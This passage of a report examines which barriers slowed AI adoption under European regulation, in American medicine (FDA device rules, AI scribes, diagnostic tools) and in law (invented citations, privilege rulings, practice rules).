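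A company that provides a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A company that provides one of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For models on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

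These duties fall on providers, so an office worker using a chatbot will hardly notice them. They could slow uptake if providers held models back from Europe, or speed it up if better documentation helped customers' lawyers approve a purchase. Their effect is not known, because the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months and AI use was already growing quickly before the duties began.

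### Too late to matter, or slow in ways that surveys miss?

The AI Act appears to have come too late to slow general-purpose AI products. When its first duties for general-purpose models applied in August 2025, hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT every week, and its duties for high-risk uses have still not begun. The GDPR, however, was already more than four years old when ChatGPT appeared. Regulators had the power to act early, and Italy used it, but they mostly chose to negotiate about notices and forms while the products stayed on sale.

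The other reading is that legal uncertainty slows firms before any regulator gets involved. If an insurer wants a language model to summarise customers' claims, its lawyers have to establish where the provider stores the data, whether it trains on them and who is liable for a wrong summary. They may also have to write a formal assessment of the risks to customers and, if the model will influence decisions about people, work out whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk. The project might start a year later or shrink to something that needs no customer data, even though nobody has forbidden it. Wallace and Castro expected this too, predicting that many companies would follow the strictest interpretation of an unclear law.

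Firms' stated reasons give this reading some support, since British firms planning to use AI named unclear regulation more often than firms in general did. But American insurers also have lawyers who worry about leaked data and liability, so European law does not cause all of this delay. To measure how much it does cause, we would need records of how long the same purchase takes in otherwise similar European and American firms.

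The Omnibus may offer another test. If fear of the high-risk duties was holding firms back, European employers and banks should now adopt AI for hiring and credit faster than for uses the Act does not regulate. The test is imperfect because a firm that expects the duties to arrive in December 2027 may keep waiting.

The GDPR is still in force and has delayed several AI products by months, but consumers used the chatbots that were available. When ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, some people there looked for ways round the block within days. Public unease did not prevent mass use either, although some people still refuse to use AI on ethical or privacy grounds.

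Whether regulation slowed adoption by **businesses** is *undecided*. It could plausibly have done so, because a company can't avoid a legal review as easily as a person at home can avoid a block. But adoption varies more between EU countries under the same law than between Europe and America, and nobody has separated the effect of legal uncertainty from the effects of management, skills and the mix of industries.

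## Which barriers mattered in medicine?

Nearly three-quarters of American doctors in an early 2026 survey used AI in their practice, mostly to summarise research and to write notes and other documents. Far fewer used it to help with a diagnosis, which was the main subject of the debate about medical AI before 2020. The tools that spread fastest were those that doctors or patients could start using without waiting for regulatory approval.

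### Hinton's forecast and the replies to it

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In Inside Story's fuller version of the remark, Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no objection from the two other AI researchers on stage.

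As Gans points out, the remark combined a prediction with advice. The prediction was only about what software would be able to do, but the advice also assumed that hospitals would adopt the software almost at once, since an American doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist in about 2021.

Others made similar forecasts. *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?* quotes a 2016 article by Chockley and Emanuel, who thought machine learning could end radiology "as a thriving specialty". It also lists radiologists' reasons for dismissing the idea. They doubted that software would ever match their skill and expected patients not to trust it. They also thought that the problem of legal liability could not be solved, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, would therefore never let machines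 replace them.

Other forecasts predicted a smaller role for AI. *The Impact of Information Technology on Radiology Services*, also from 2016, expected AI to act as a first filter for scans within five to ten years, once developers had tested their algorithms and regulators had approved them. Doctors would still examine the images afterwards. A 2019 review, *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, also expected doctors to keep verifying the results.

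Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, gave a much more detailed account of the obstacles. All five worked for Google Health or DeepMind, so they were explaining the slow progress of a technology they were helping to build. They called real deployments "rare" despite a large number of promising studies, and gave several reasons:

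- Researchers had mostly tested AI on old records. Of 516 studies of AI for medical images, only 6% had tested it on data from another institution. One algorithm for spotting pneumonia had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines, a clue that might mislead it in a different hospital.
- Accurate software did not always help patients. In one trial, automated interpretation of babies' heart rates during labour brought no improvement for mothers or babies.
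- Hospitals kept patients' data in separate systems for scans, laboratory results, prescriptions and insurance, which were very hard to bring together.
- Regulators were used to approving a finished product, while developers would keep updating their software.
- AI could fit badly with clinical work. After the FDA approved software for reading mammograms in the late 1990s, doctors called back more women for further tests, with no better outcomes. Staff who get too many automatic warnings also stop paying attention to them.

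Kelly and colleagues did not discuss liability, or who would pay for the software.

### Image-reading devices

The need for approval did not keep image-reading software off the market. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, the FDA authorised ten AI devices in the ten years from 1995, and 253 in 2024. By 4 September 2026, its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

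Approval was easier than many radiologists had expected. When the list had 1,247 devices, 96% had come through 510(k) clearance, a route for products substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer often doesn't have to run a new clinical trial, which makes clearance faster. But clearance leaves Kelly and colleagues' first two problems unsolved, because a hospital can buy a cleared device without knowing whether it will help patients. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) describes a review of 65 randomised trials of clinical AI. In nearly 40% of them, patients did no better than with standard care.

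The FDA's list counts products but doesn't show how many hospitals use them. The closest figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 17% of doctors said they used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey covered doctors in every specialty and included tools that don't read images, so use among radiologists could be much higher.

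Payment may explain some of the gap between clearance and use. American insurers usually pay for a scan and a radiologist's reading of it, but add nothing when software has helped. A hospital therefore has to recover the software's cost in another way, such as by getting through more scans. Some tools save enough time to make that possible. Potretzke, a Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop one such tool, saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with it, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). A tool that only makes readings more accurate may be better for patients, but its cost is harder for the hospital to recover.

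Radiologists have done well. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to a Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The radiology experts who spoke to CNN thought the likely causes were an ageing population and growing demand for scans.

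Hinton's longer deadline passed in 2026, and the advice was clearly wrong. If medical schools had followed it, hospitals would now be short of radiologists. The prediction about ability is harder to judge because Hinton didn't say which tasks it covered. Most cleared devices detect one condition or a few, while a radiologist has to notice anything unusual in the scan, even if nobody asked about it. Employment and pay figures don't show whether radiologists kept their jobs because the law and the payment system protected them or because the software could do only part of the work.

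### Where the regulator draws the line

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter (2026) set out the conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
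2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Software that looks for pneumonia in a chest X-ray is therefore a device, even if a radiologist checks every result. Software that lists suitable antibiotics based on a patient's age, kidney function and type of infection can be exempt, provided the doctor can see the guideline behind each suggestion. A language model can meet the fourth condition more easily if it cites the papers it used, though a busy doctor may not read them.

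The FDA relaxed its approach slightly on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had made it hard for software that gave only one recommendation to qualify for the exemption. According to Covington (2026), the agency will no longer enforce its device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to judge when the policy applies.

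Larger changes may follow. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). They range from tools that give patients information to systems that can start a clinical order, such as a test. The Chamber, a business group, supports these two criteria but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products. The paper drew more than 500 responses, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

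### Systems that work without a doctor

A few systems already make medical decisions without a doctor's approval, under narrow conditions. The oldest is LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of an adult with diabetes. Without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs, the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

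The software's developers had tested it in primary care offices, in one of the few studies Kelly and colleagues found that followed new patients instead of using old records. It has had its own billing code since 2021, so a clinic can charge for the test. Validation, approval and payment therefore no longer blocked its use, but it answers only one question, and a specialist still treats anyone who tests positive.

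More recently, in January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the company took out malpractice insurance that covers the software. Utah could allow this because American states, not the FDA, decide who may practise medicine.

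### Software that drafts visit notes

Doctors spend much of their day writing notes on appointments. An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation, then uses a language model to draft the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Scribes needed no FDA clearance because writing down a conversation isn't diagnosis or treatment. Some products could need clearance in the future. The Miami Herald reports that Abridge, a large scribe company, is adding tools that support medical decisions.

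Scribes also needed little equipment or training. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* describes a pilot that the University of Chicago Medical Center began in July 2024. Clinicians had to attend one hour of online training and used an app on their own phones. They asked patients for consent and checked the draft note before moving it into the patient's record. According to *Large Language Models in Surgery*, the main scribes now connect to the largest American health record systems, and some companies that sell those systems have built their own scribes. Hospitals had already paid for the record systems, so scribes could build on an earlier complementary investment.

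In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of doctors using AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in early 2026. That category includes more than AI scribes. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21% of the 8,581 clinicians in a study at five American academic institutions had adopted an AI scribe.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But this early study followed 263 clinicians without a comparison group, and people often feel better about a new tool in its first month.

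Randomised trials have since found smaller or less certain benefits. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors were given one of two scribes or neither. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the comparison group, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%. Doctors with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no clear saving. Both groups reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but these were secondary measures, and the doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Doctors who used the scribes also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

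The doctors with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, the scribe cut the time spent on each of their notes by about a third (9.5 ÷ 29.5 ≈ 32%). A scribe may therefore save a doctor a good deal of time in the visits where it is used, but little over the whole week. The DAX Copilot figures fit this explanation less well, since doctors used it in slightly more visits but didn't clearly save time.

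A second trial, in Wisconsin, gave 66 clinicians access to an AI scribe at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies*, 2026). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that with the scribe, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation and felt less exhausted. Their professional fulfilment did not clearly improve.

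The two trials are consistent with the larger study of five institutions, which found modest time savings and about one extra appointment per clinician every two weeks. Adopters in that study were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. One of the researchers, Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, said the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. Some doctors may find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing.

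*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that covers 13 studies of AI scribes, describes the evidence on them as limited. Two products dominate the research, and results vary so much that a hospital adopting scribes could see no improvement in burnout. The review also found one study in which image-reading software gave staff more work, and one in which automatic warnings about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did the same.

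### Doctors' questions

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% used AI for at least one of 17 purposes, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The association added two of the 17 purposes in 2026, which may account for a little of the increase.

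Among doctors' uses of AI, looking up medical knowledge grew fastest. The share using it to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39% in about a year. Many of them probably used OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers medical questions with references to journals. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. These users include nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as doctors.

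OpenEvidence avoided the problem of payment. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), the service is free to anyone with the identification number that the federal government gives to licensed health professionals, and advertisements from drug and device companies pay for it. A doctor can sign up without asking a hospital to buy anything. A possible drawback is that companies that sell treatments are funding a tool that doctors use to choose them.

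The Harvard study's corresponding author, Anupam Jena, contrasts the fast adoption of OpenEvidence with that of electronic health records, which was slow and "only really occurred after government regulation". A hospital had to buy a record system, move its data and change how everyone worked. Using OpenEvidence requires none of that. The comparison supports the friction arguments as an explanation of why the same profession adopted one technology slowly and the other quickly.

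Doctors also use OpenEvidence fairly often. Boing Boing reports that they consulted it during nearly 27 million encounters with patients in April 2026, which is nearly 40 encounters per user if there were about as many users as in June. Surveys can miss this kind of use, since a doctor who looks something up on a phone may not think of it as AI that the practice has adopted. That could partly explain why Boing Boing's figure of two-thirds is so much higher than the survey's 39%, although the survey was also a few months earlier.

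In the Harvard study, 51.9% of doctors' queries concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. A French-language blog post, *OpenEvidence* (2026), adds that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own specialty, depending on the specialty. Doctors most need help with these questions, but they are also least able to spot wrong answers to them. The Harvard study did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited, and three of its authors worked for OpenEvidence.

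### Patients who ask a chatbot first

A patient can ask ChatGPT about a rash at midnight, without an appointment or an insurer's approval. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That would be more than a quarter of its users at the time, though the figure probably includes questions about diet and exercise.

Doctors see only part of their patients' use of AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most patients told them. Doctors were fairly comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and their side effects, but nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret a pathology result. They can't prevent this, because a patient who can see the result online can paste it into a chatbot before the doctor calls.

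Medical device law hardly applies to these conversations. Its exemption for decision support covers only tools for health professionals, but a general chatbot doesn't need the exemption if its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosing or treating disease. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, doesn't usually apply either. It covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them, but not what people choose to tell a technology company about themselves.

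Patients now use chatbots to get around the barriers to medical advice, but they still face most of the barriers to medical care. If a chatbot correctly suggests an antibiotic, the patient still has to go to a clinic for a prescription. No one knows how often chatbots save patients an unnecessary visit or delay a necessary one.

### From simulated cases to real patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the doctors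 47%.

The second result matters more for everyday medicine, and the gap is still very large. Ten years after Hinton's remark, doubts that AI could ever match doctors at diagnosis look much weaker. But real patients, unlike simulated ones, may forget symptoms, refuse tests or wait two weeks for a scan, and doctors often have to examine them by hand.

The hard cases also all involved patients who were ill, so they can't show how often a system would raise a false alarm about a healthy person. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious rare disease, and that a system finds all of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would send about 50 healthy people for further tests, or five for each sick person.

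Even a system that avoids false alarms would have to fit into the way a hospital works. If doctors treat its diagnosis as advice, the result depends on when they accept it, and they may overrule it when it is right. If it orders tests by itself, it moves towards the riskiest end of the FDA's proposed scale. Before allowing that, a hospital would reasonably want a trial that measured patient outcomes, because accurate software has failed to help patients before.

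Other tests suggest where problems may remain. In a study described in epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), 21 language models named the final diagnosis fairly well but struggled to list the other possibilities a doctor should consider. The study appeared in April 2026, so newer models may do better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, point out that researchers have mostly tested medical AI on hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built a test from 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence, which is closer to how doctors use these tools than a diagnostic puzzle is.

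### Does medicine lag behind?

The evidence on AI doesn't support the common view that medicine is slow to adopt technology. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 19.8% of firms nationally used AI in May 2026. It identifies two industries well above that rate, information (39.7%) and finance (33.9%). It names retail, at about 14%, as below the national rate and puts health care in neither group.

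These figures count firms, so a small practice that has bought no AI may answer no even though its doctors consult OpenEvidence every day. Individual doctors seem to use AI more than most workers do. In late 2025 about 41% of employed Americans used generative AI for their job, and a few weeks later 72% of doctors used some kind of AI. The doctors' survey listed 17 specific uses, which tends to raise reported use. Doctors are also more educated than the average worker, so a comparison with other professionals would be fairer, but even then doctors are unlikely to be far behind.

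### A verdict for each barrier

AI scribes, most medical search tools and general chatbots reached their users without device approval. Where approval was required, the FDA still cleared well over a thousand products. The requirement may be holding back software that would diagnose a wide range of diseases on its own, but no trial has yet shown that such a product is ready.

Many clinicians also adopted AI without waiting for validation. Hundreds of thousands took up a search tool while researchers were still working out how to test it on real questions. Yet in the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of doctors said it was important for a trusted body to check an AI tool's safety and effectiveness before they adopted it. Kelly and colleagues were right that the evidence was weak, but weak evidence delayed use less than they expected.

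The verdict on **liability** is *undecided*. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion from AI generally remains responsible for the decision, and 31% of doctors ranked clear rules on liability first among seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate them. Liability has not stopped doctors from using AI for advice. It may be one reason few systems act on their own, but the limits of the software may be another.

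Patients *bypassed* **privacy** law, and its effect on adoption by doctors is *undecided*. A hospital that wants an outside company to process patient records needs a contract in which the company accepts duties under HIPAA, but a doctor can ask a general question that identifies no one without such a contract. Among doctors, 71% were concerned about patient privacy when using AI that their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for AI that it had. These concerns could delay adoption or just steer doctors towards approved tools.

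Some medical AI tools are now paid for in new ways. Advertisers pay for the most popular medical search tool, and hospitals usually pay for AI scribes, hoping to keep their doctors or see more patients. Payment remains a barrier for image-reading devices, though nobody has measured how many hospitals it deters.

The uses of AI that have spread most in medicine *bypassed* the barrier of **poor data**. An AI scribe works from the conversation in the room and a search tool works from published research, so neither needs a hospital to gather years of its own records first. Software that predicts which patients will become ill still needs those records.

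The argument that AI would **fit poorly with clinical work** *held up*, in that poor fit limited how much doctors used AI and how much they gained from it. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors could use an AI scribe at every visit but did so in only about a third. They had to check its drafts, and it saved them little time over the working day. This barrier has hardly been tested for diagnostic AI, because so few hospitals have reorganised their work around it.

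## Which barriers mattered in law?

In the early 2010s, lawyers at the largest American firms billed only about 4% of their hours to reviewing documents for lawsuits, although newspapers were reporting that software had begun to replace lawyers in this work. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), the law professor Remus and the economist Levy used figures like this to estimate how much legal work computers could take over. They had posted a draft in December 2015, according to an article by Pat Murphy.

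### How Remus and Levy made their estimate

Remus and Levy used invoices from 2012 to early 2015, provided by a company that checks legal bills for corporate clients. The 2014 invoices alone were worth $2.31 billion. Lawyers label each item on a bill with one of 114 codes, which Remus and Levy combined into 13 tasks. They then sorted the tasks by how much of each they thought computers could do.

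| Expected effect of computers | Tasks | Share of hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Assumed saving | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting documents, case administration, due diligence, research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, investigating facts, other communication, negotiation, managing documents | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

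The last column adds up to nearly 14% of all hours. Remus and Levy, who used only the hours for 2014, got 13%. They assumed that law firms would adopt the technology slowly and lose these hours over five years, or 2.5% a year.

They expected light effects on most work because the machine learning of the time needed tasks with a regular pattern and worked poorly in situations unlike its training examples. A client's letter might depend on common sense that no programmer had written down. This part of the argument no longer holds, because language models can read such a letter and draft a reply. Yet moving legal writing and "other communication" into the moderate group would raise the total by less than three percentage points. The estimate depends much more on the assumed saving of 19%, which came from a study of one large bank. The estimate also leaves out lawyers who practise alone, about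 40% of the profession.

Remus and Levy thought that even useful software would meet resistance. Firms that bill by the hour have little reason to work faster, partners pay for new technology out of their own profits, and many lawyers dislike anything mathematical. Remus and Levy also thought that rules against the "unauthorised practice of law", which stop anyone without a licence from giving legal advice, held back new technology unnecessarily. The ABA Journal, published by the American Bar Association, adds that worries about ethics and privacy had long made lawyers slow to adopt new tools.

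### Lawyers started before their firms did

In autumn 2025, nearly 70% of legal professionals used generative AI for work, more than double the share a year earlier, according to a survey of over 1,300 people by the software company 8am (LawSites, *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year*, 2026). At about the same time, 41% of employed Americans used generative AI for their job. Most law firms still had no formal AI policy or training, so evidently many lawyers began using AI without waiting for their partners to decide.

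Other surveys give different rates, largely because they count different things:

- Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers more than 700 lawyers and counts any use of AI at work.
- Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of attorneys at law firms used AI at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year, and was 56% among lawyers employed by companies.
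- Teske (2026), in *AI adoption surges across legal industry, survey finds*, gives a rate of 78% from a survey by the software company Litify.
- LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026) has 69% "using or planning to use" generative AI, so the share already using it must be lower.

Companies that sell software, research or news to lawyers ran all five surveys. Lawyers who are interested in technology may be more likely to answer them, which would make every rate too high. The American Bar Association's second report on AI also covers adoption. Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA's Second Report* (2025) also reports that most legal professionals use AI, but argues that they don't fully appreciate the practical and ethical problems.

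Counting firms instead of people changes the result again. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that in 2025, all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that described their technology used AI tools made for legal work. A firm would count even if only one team had a subscription. The Census Bureau found that about a third of all American professional services firms, most of which are small, used AI at the end of 2025.

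The ABA Journal calls lawyers' adoption of AI "rapid and unsupervised". Lawyers therefore *bypassed* partners' caution in their own use of AI. That caution may still limit how deeply firms adopt it, since the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) finds that firms are still working out policies, training and how to connect AI to their existing systems.

### Invented cases

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injured passenger's claim against an airline. The lawyers had filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. A language model produces text that resembles a real citation, without any guarantee that the case exists.

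The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers, but two years later he called this hope naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*). The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about such filings. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Law (2025), in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 American ones, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

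The database grew by about five decisions a day in 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025. Some of the growth comes from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented cases, and from older decisions that Charlotin added late. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so it overstates the number of lawyers caught. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) points out that the known cases are a tiny share of American litigation, though courts may miss others.

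AI research tools for lawyers try to prevent invented citations by searching a database of real legal documents and having a language model write an answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. These included answers that cited a real case for a claim it didn't support, so checking that a case exists is not enough. Magesh and colleagues tested products from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer errors.

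### Did penalties slow lawyers down?

Penalties don't appear to have slowed lawyers' use of AI much, since use more than doubled in the year to autumn 2025, while courts were punishing a growing number of lawyers. Growth might have been faster without the penalties, which one could test by comparing lawyers who appear before strict judges with those who appear before lenient ones, or litigators with lawyers who never file anything in court. Social Science Space describes the penalties up to January 2026 as relatively moderate, so they may have been too small to deter many people.

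It is also unclear whether penalties made lawyers check more carefully. According to UNC Law Library, one American state now requires anyone who files a court document to confirm that its legal sources are real and its citations are accurate. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically. But courts issued about nine times as many decisions on invented material in 2025 as in all earlier years together (roughly 640 compared with 70), while the number of lawyers using AI grew far less. Each lawyer may have used AI more often, and courts became better at spotting errors, but these figures don't show that checking improved enough to keep up.

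A model's mistakes are a limit of the technology, while the duty to check its work is deployment friction. The verdict on checking is *shifted*, both for lawyers and for people who represent themselves, because the duty did not stop them from starting to use AI, but someone still has to do the checking later. If the person who filed the document hasn't checked it, the judge and the other side have to, and judges complain that this distracts them from the merits of the case.

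### Are conversations with a chatbot confidential?

American lawyers must keep their clients' information secret. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises them to get a client's informed consent before putting such information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. Separately, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice, even to a court. The related work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

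In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protection covered a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write reports on possible defences after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these conversations when they searched his home.

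Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting the claim of privilege:

1. Claude is not an attorney.
2. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities.
3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which itself replies that it can't give any. Rakoff thought this point was closer, since Heppner meant to discuss the results with lawyers.

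The work product doctrine did not protect the reports either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, that information lost its protection too.

Other courts have protected people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using one doesn't amount to disclosing information to an opponent, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court also protected a self-represented plaintiff's work with AI, but it made the plaintiff name the tool and limited its use, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*. A person with no lawyer may therefore have more protection than someone who has a lawyer but consults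 a chatbot without the lawyer telling them to.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that *Heppner* does not settle what happens when lawyers use AI themselves, when a client uses it on a lawyer's instructions, or when the tool isn't open to the public. Rakoff suggested that a chatbot used on a lawyer's instructions might count as the lawyer's agent. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) criticise the ruling because it could discourage people from using AI to get legal help. They ask whether a defendant who needed an AI translator would also lose privilege.

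Courts can also restrict lawyers' tools directly. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes an order that kept all the evidence exchanged in one lawsuit out of AI systems that might expose it permanently. The order allowed secure, closed systems. Everlaw, which published this account, sells AI software to lawyers and benefits if they avoid public chatbots.

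Confidentiality *held up* as a limit on how deeply lawyers use AI. It restricts what they can put into a general chatbot, and it was among the main obstacles to firm-wide adoption in the Litify survey that Teske reports. It did not stop most lawyers from starting to use AI, because they can ask about a point of law without mentioning a client, or buy a closed tool. Members of the public *bypassed* it, though some may not learn until they are in court that the other side can read what they typed into a chatbot.

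### Who may give legal advice?

Rules on unauthorised practice hardly affect a licensed lawyer who uses AI, so for lawyers' own use this barrier was *bypassed*. Remus and Levy explained that a lawyer can generally hand work to people without a licence as long as the lawyer supervises them and takes responsibility for the result, and that lawyers can treat software the same way. They doubted that many lawyers knew enough to supervise it properly, and the invented citations support that doubt.

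The rules matter more to a company that sells legal help to the public. Before language models, courts had to decide whether a website that fills in legal forms was more like a clerk taking dictation, which the rules allow, or a lawyer choosing the right form, which they don't allow a website to do. Remus and Levy thought neither answer was ever clearly right. They suggested the rules might partly explain why LegalZoom, the best-known of these websites, had grown more slowly than it projected.

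In January 2023 DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", planned to have an AI system tell a defendant in traffic court, through an earpiece, what to say. Its founder cancelled the plan after state bar officials warned that it could lead to prosecution. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Only the first episode shows rules about legal practice stopping a product, because the Commission's complaint relied on advertising law that covers untested claims about any product.

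Two states had loosened their rules on who can provide legal services before ChatGPT appeared. Utah began a supervised trial in 2020 that let approved companies offer legal services in new ways, and Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021. These changes make it easier to sell a legal service built around software, but someone with a legal problem can ask ChatGPT without waiting for such a service.

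The plaintiffs in *Warner* and *Morgan* used AI to run their own cases, much as patients ask chatbots about symptoms. The law lets people represent themselves, and general chatbots aren't sold as lawyers. A chatbot can draft a complaint, but it's less useful than a lawyer because it can't appear in court or take responsibility for a mistake, and people without legal training will find it harder than a lawyer would to spot an invented case.

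Practice rules therefore still restricted products sold as a replacement for a lawyer, but the public got around them by using general chatbots. It is unknown how many people have used a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer. Many would never have hired one, and LegalZoom told Remus and Levy the same about its own customers.

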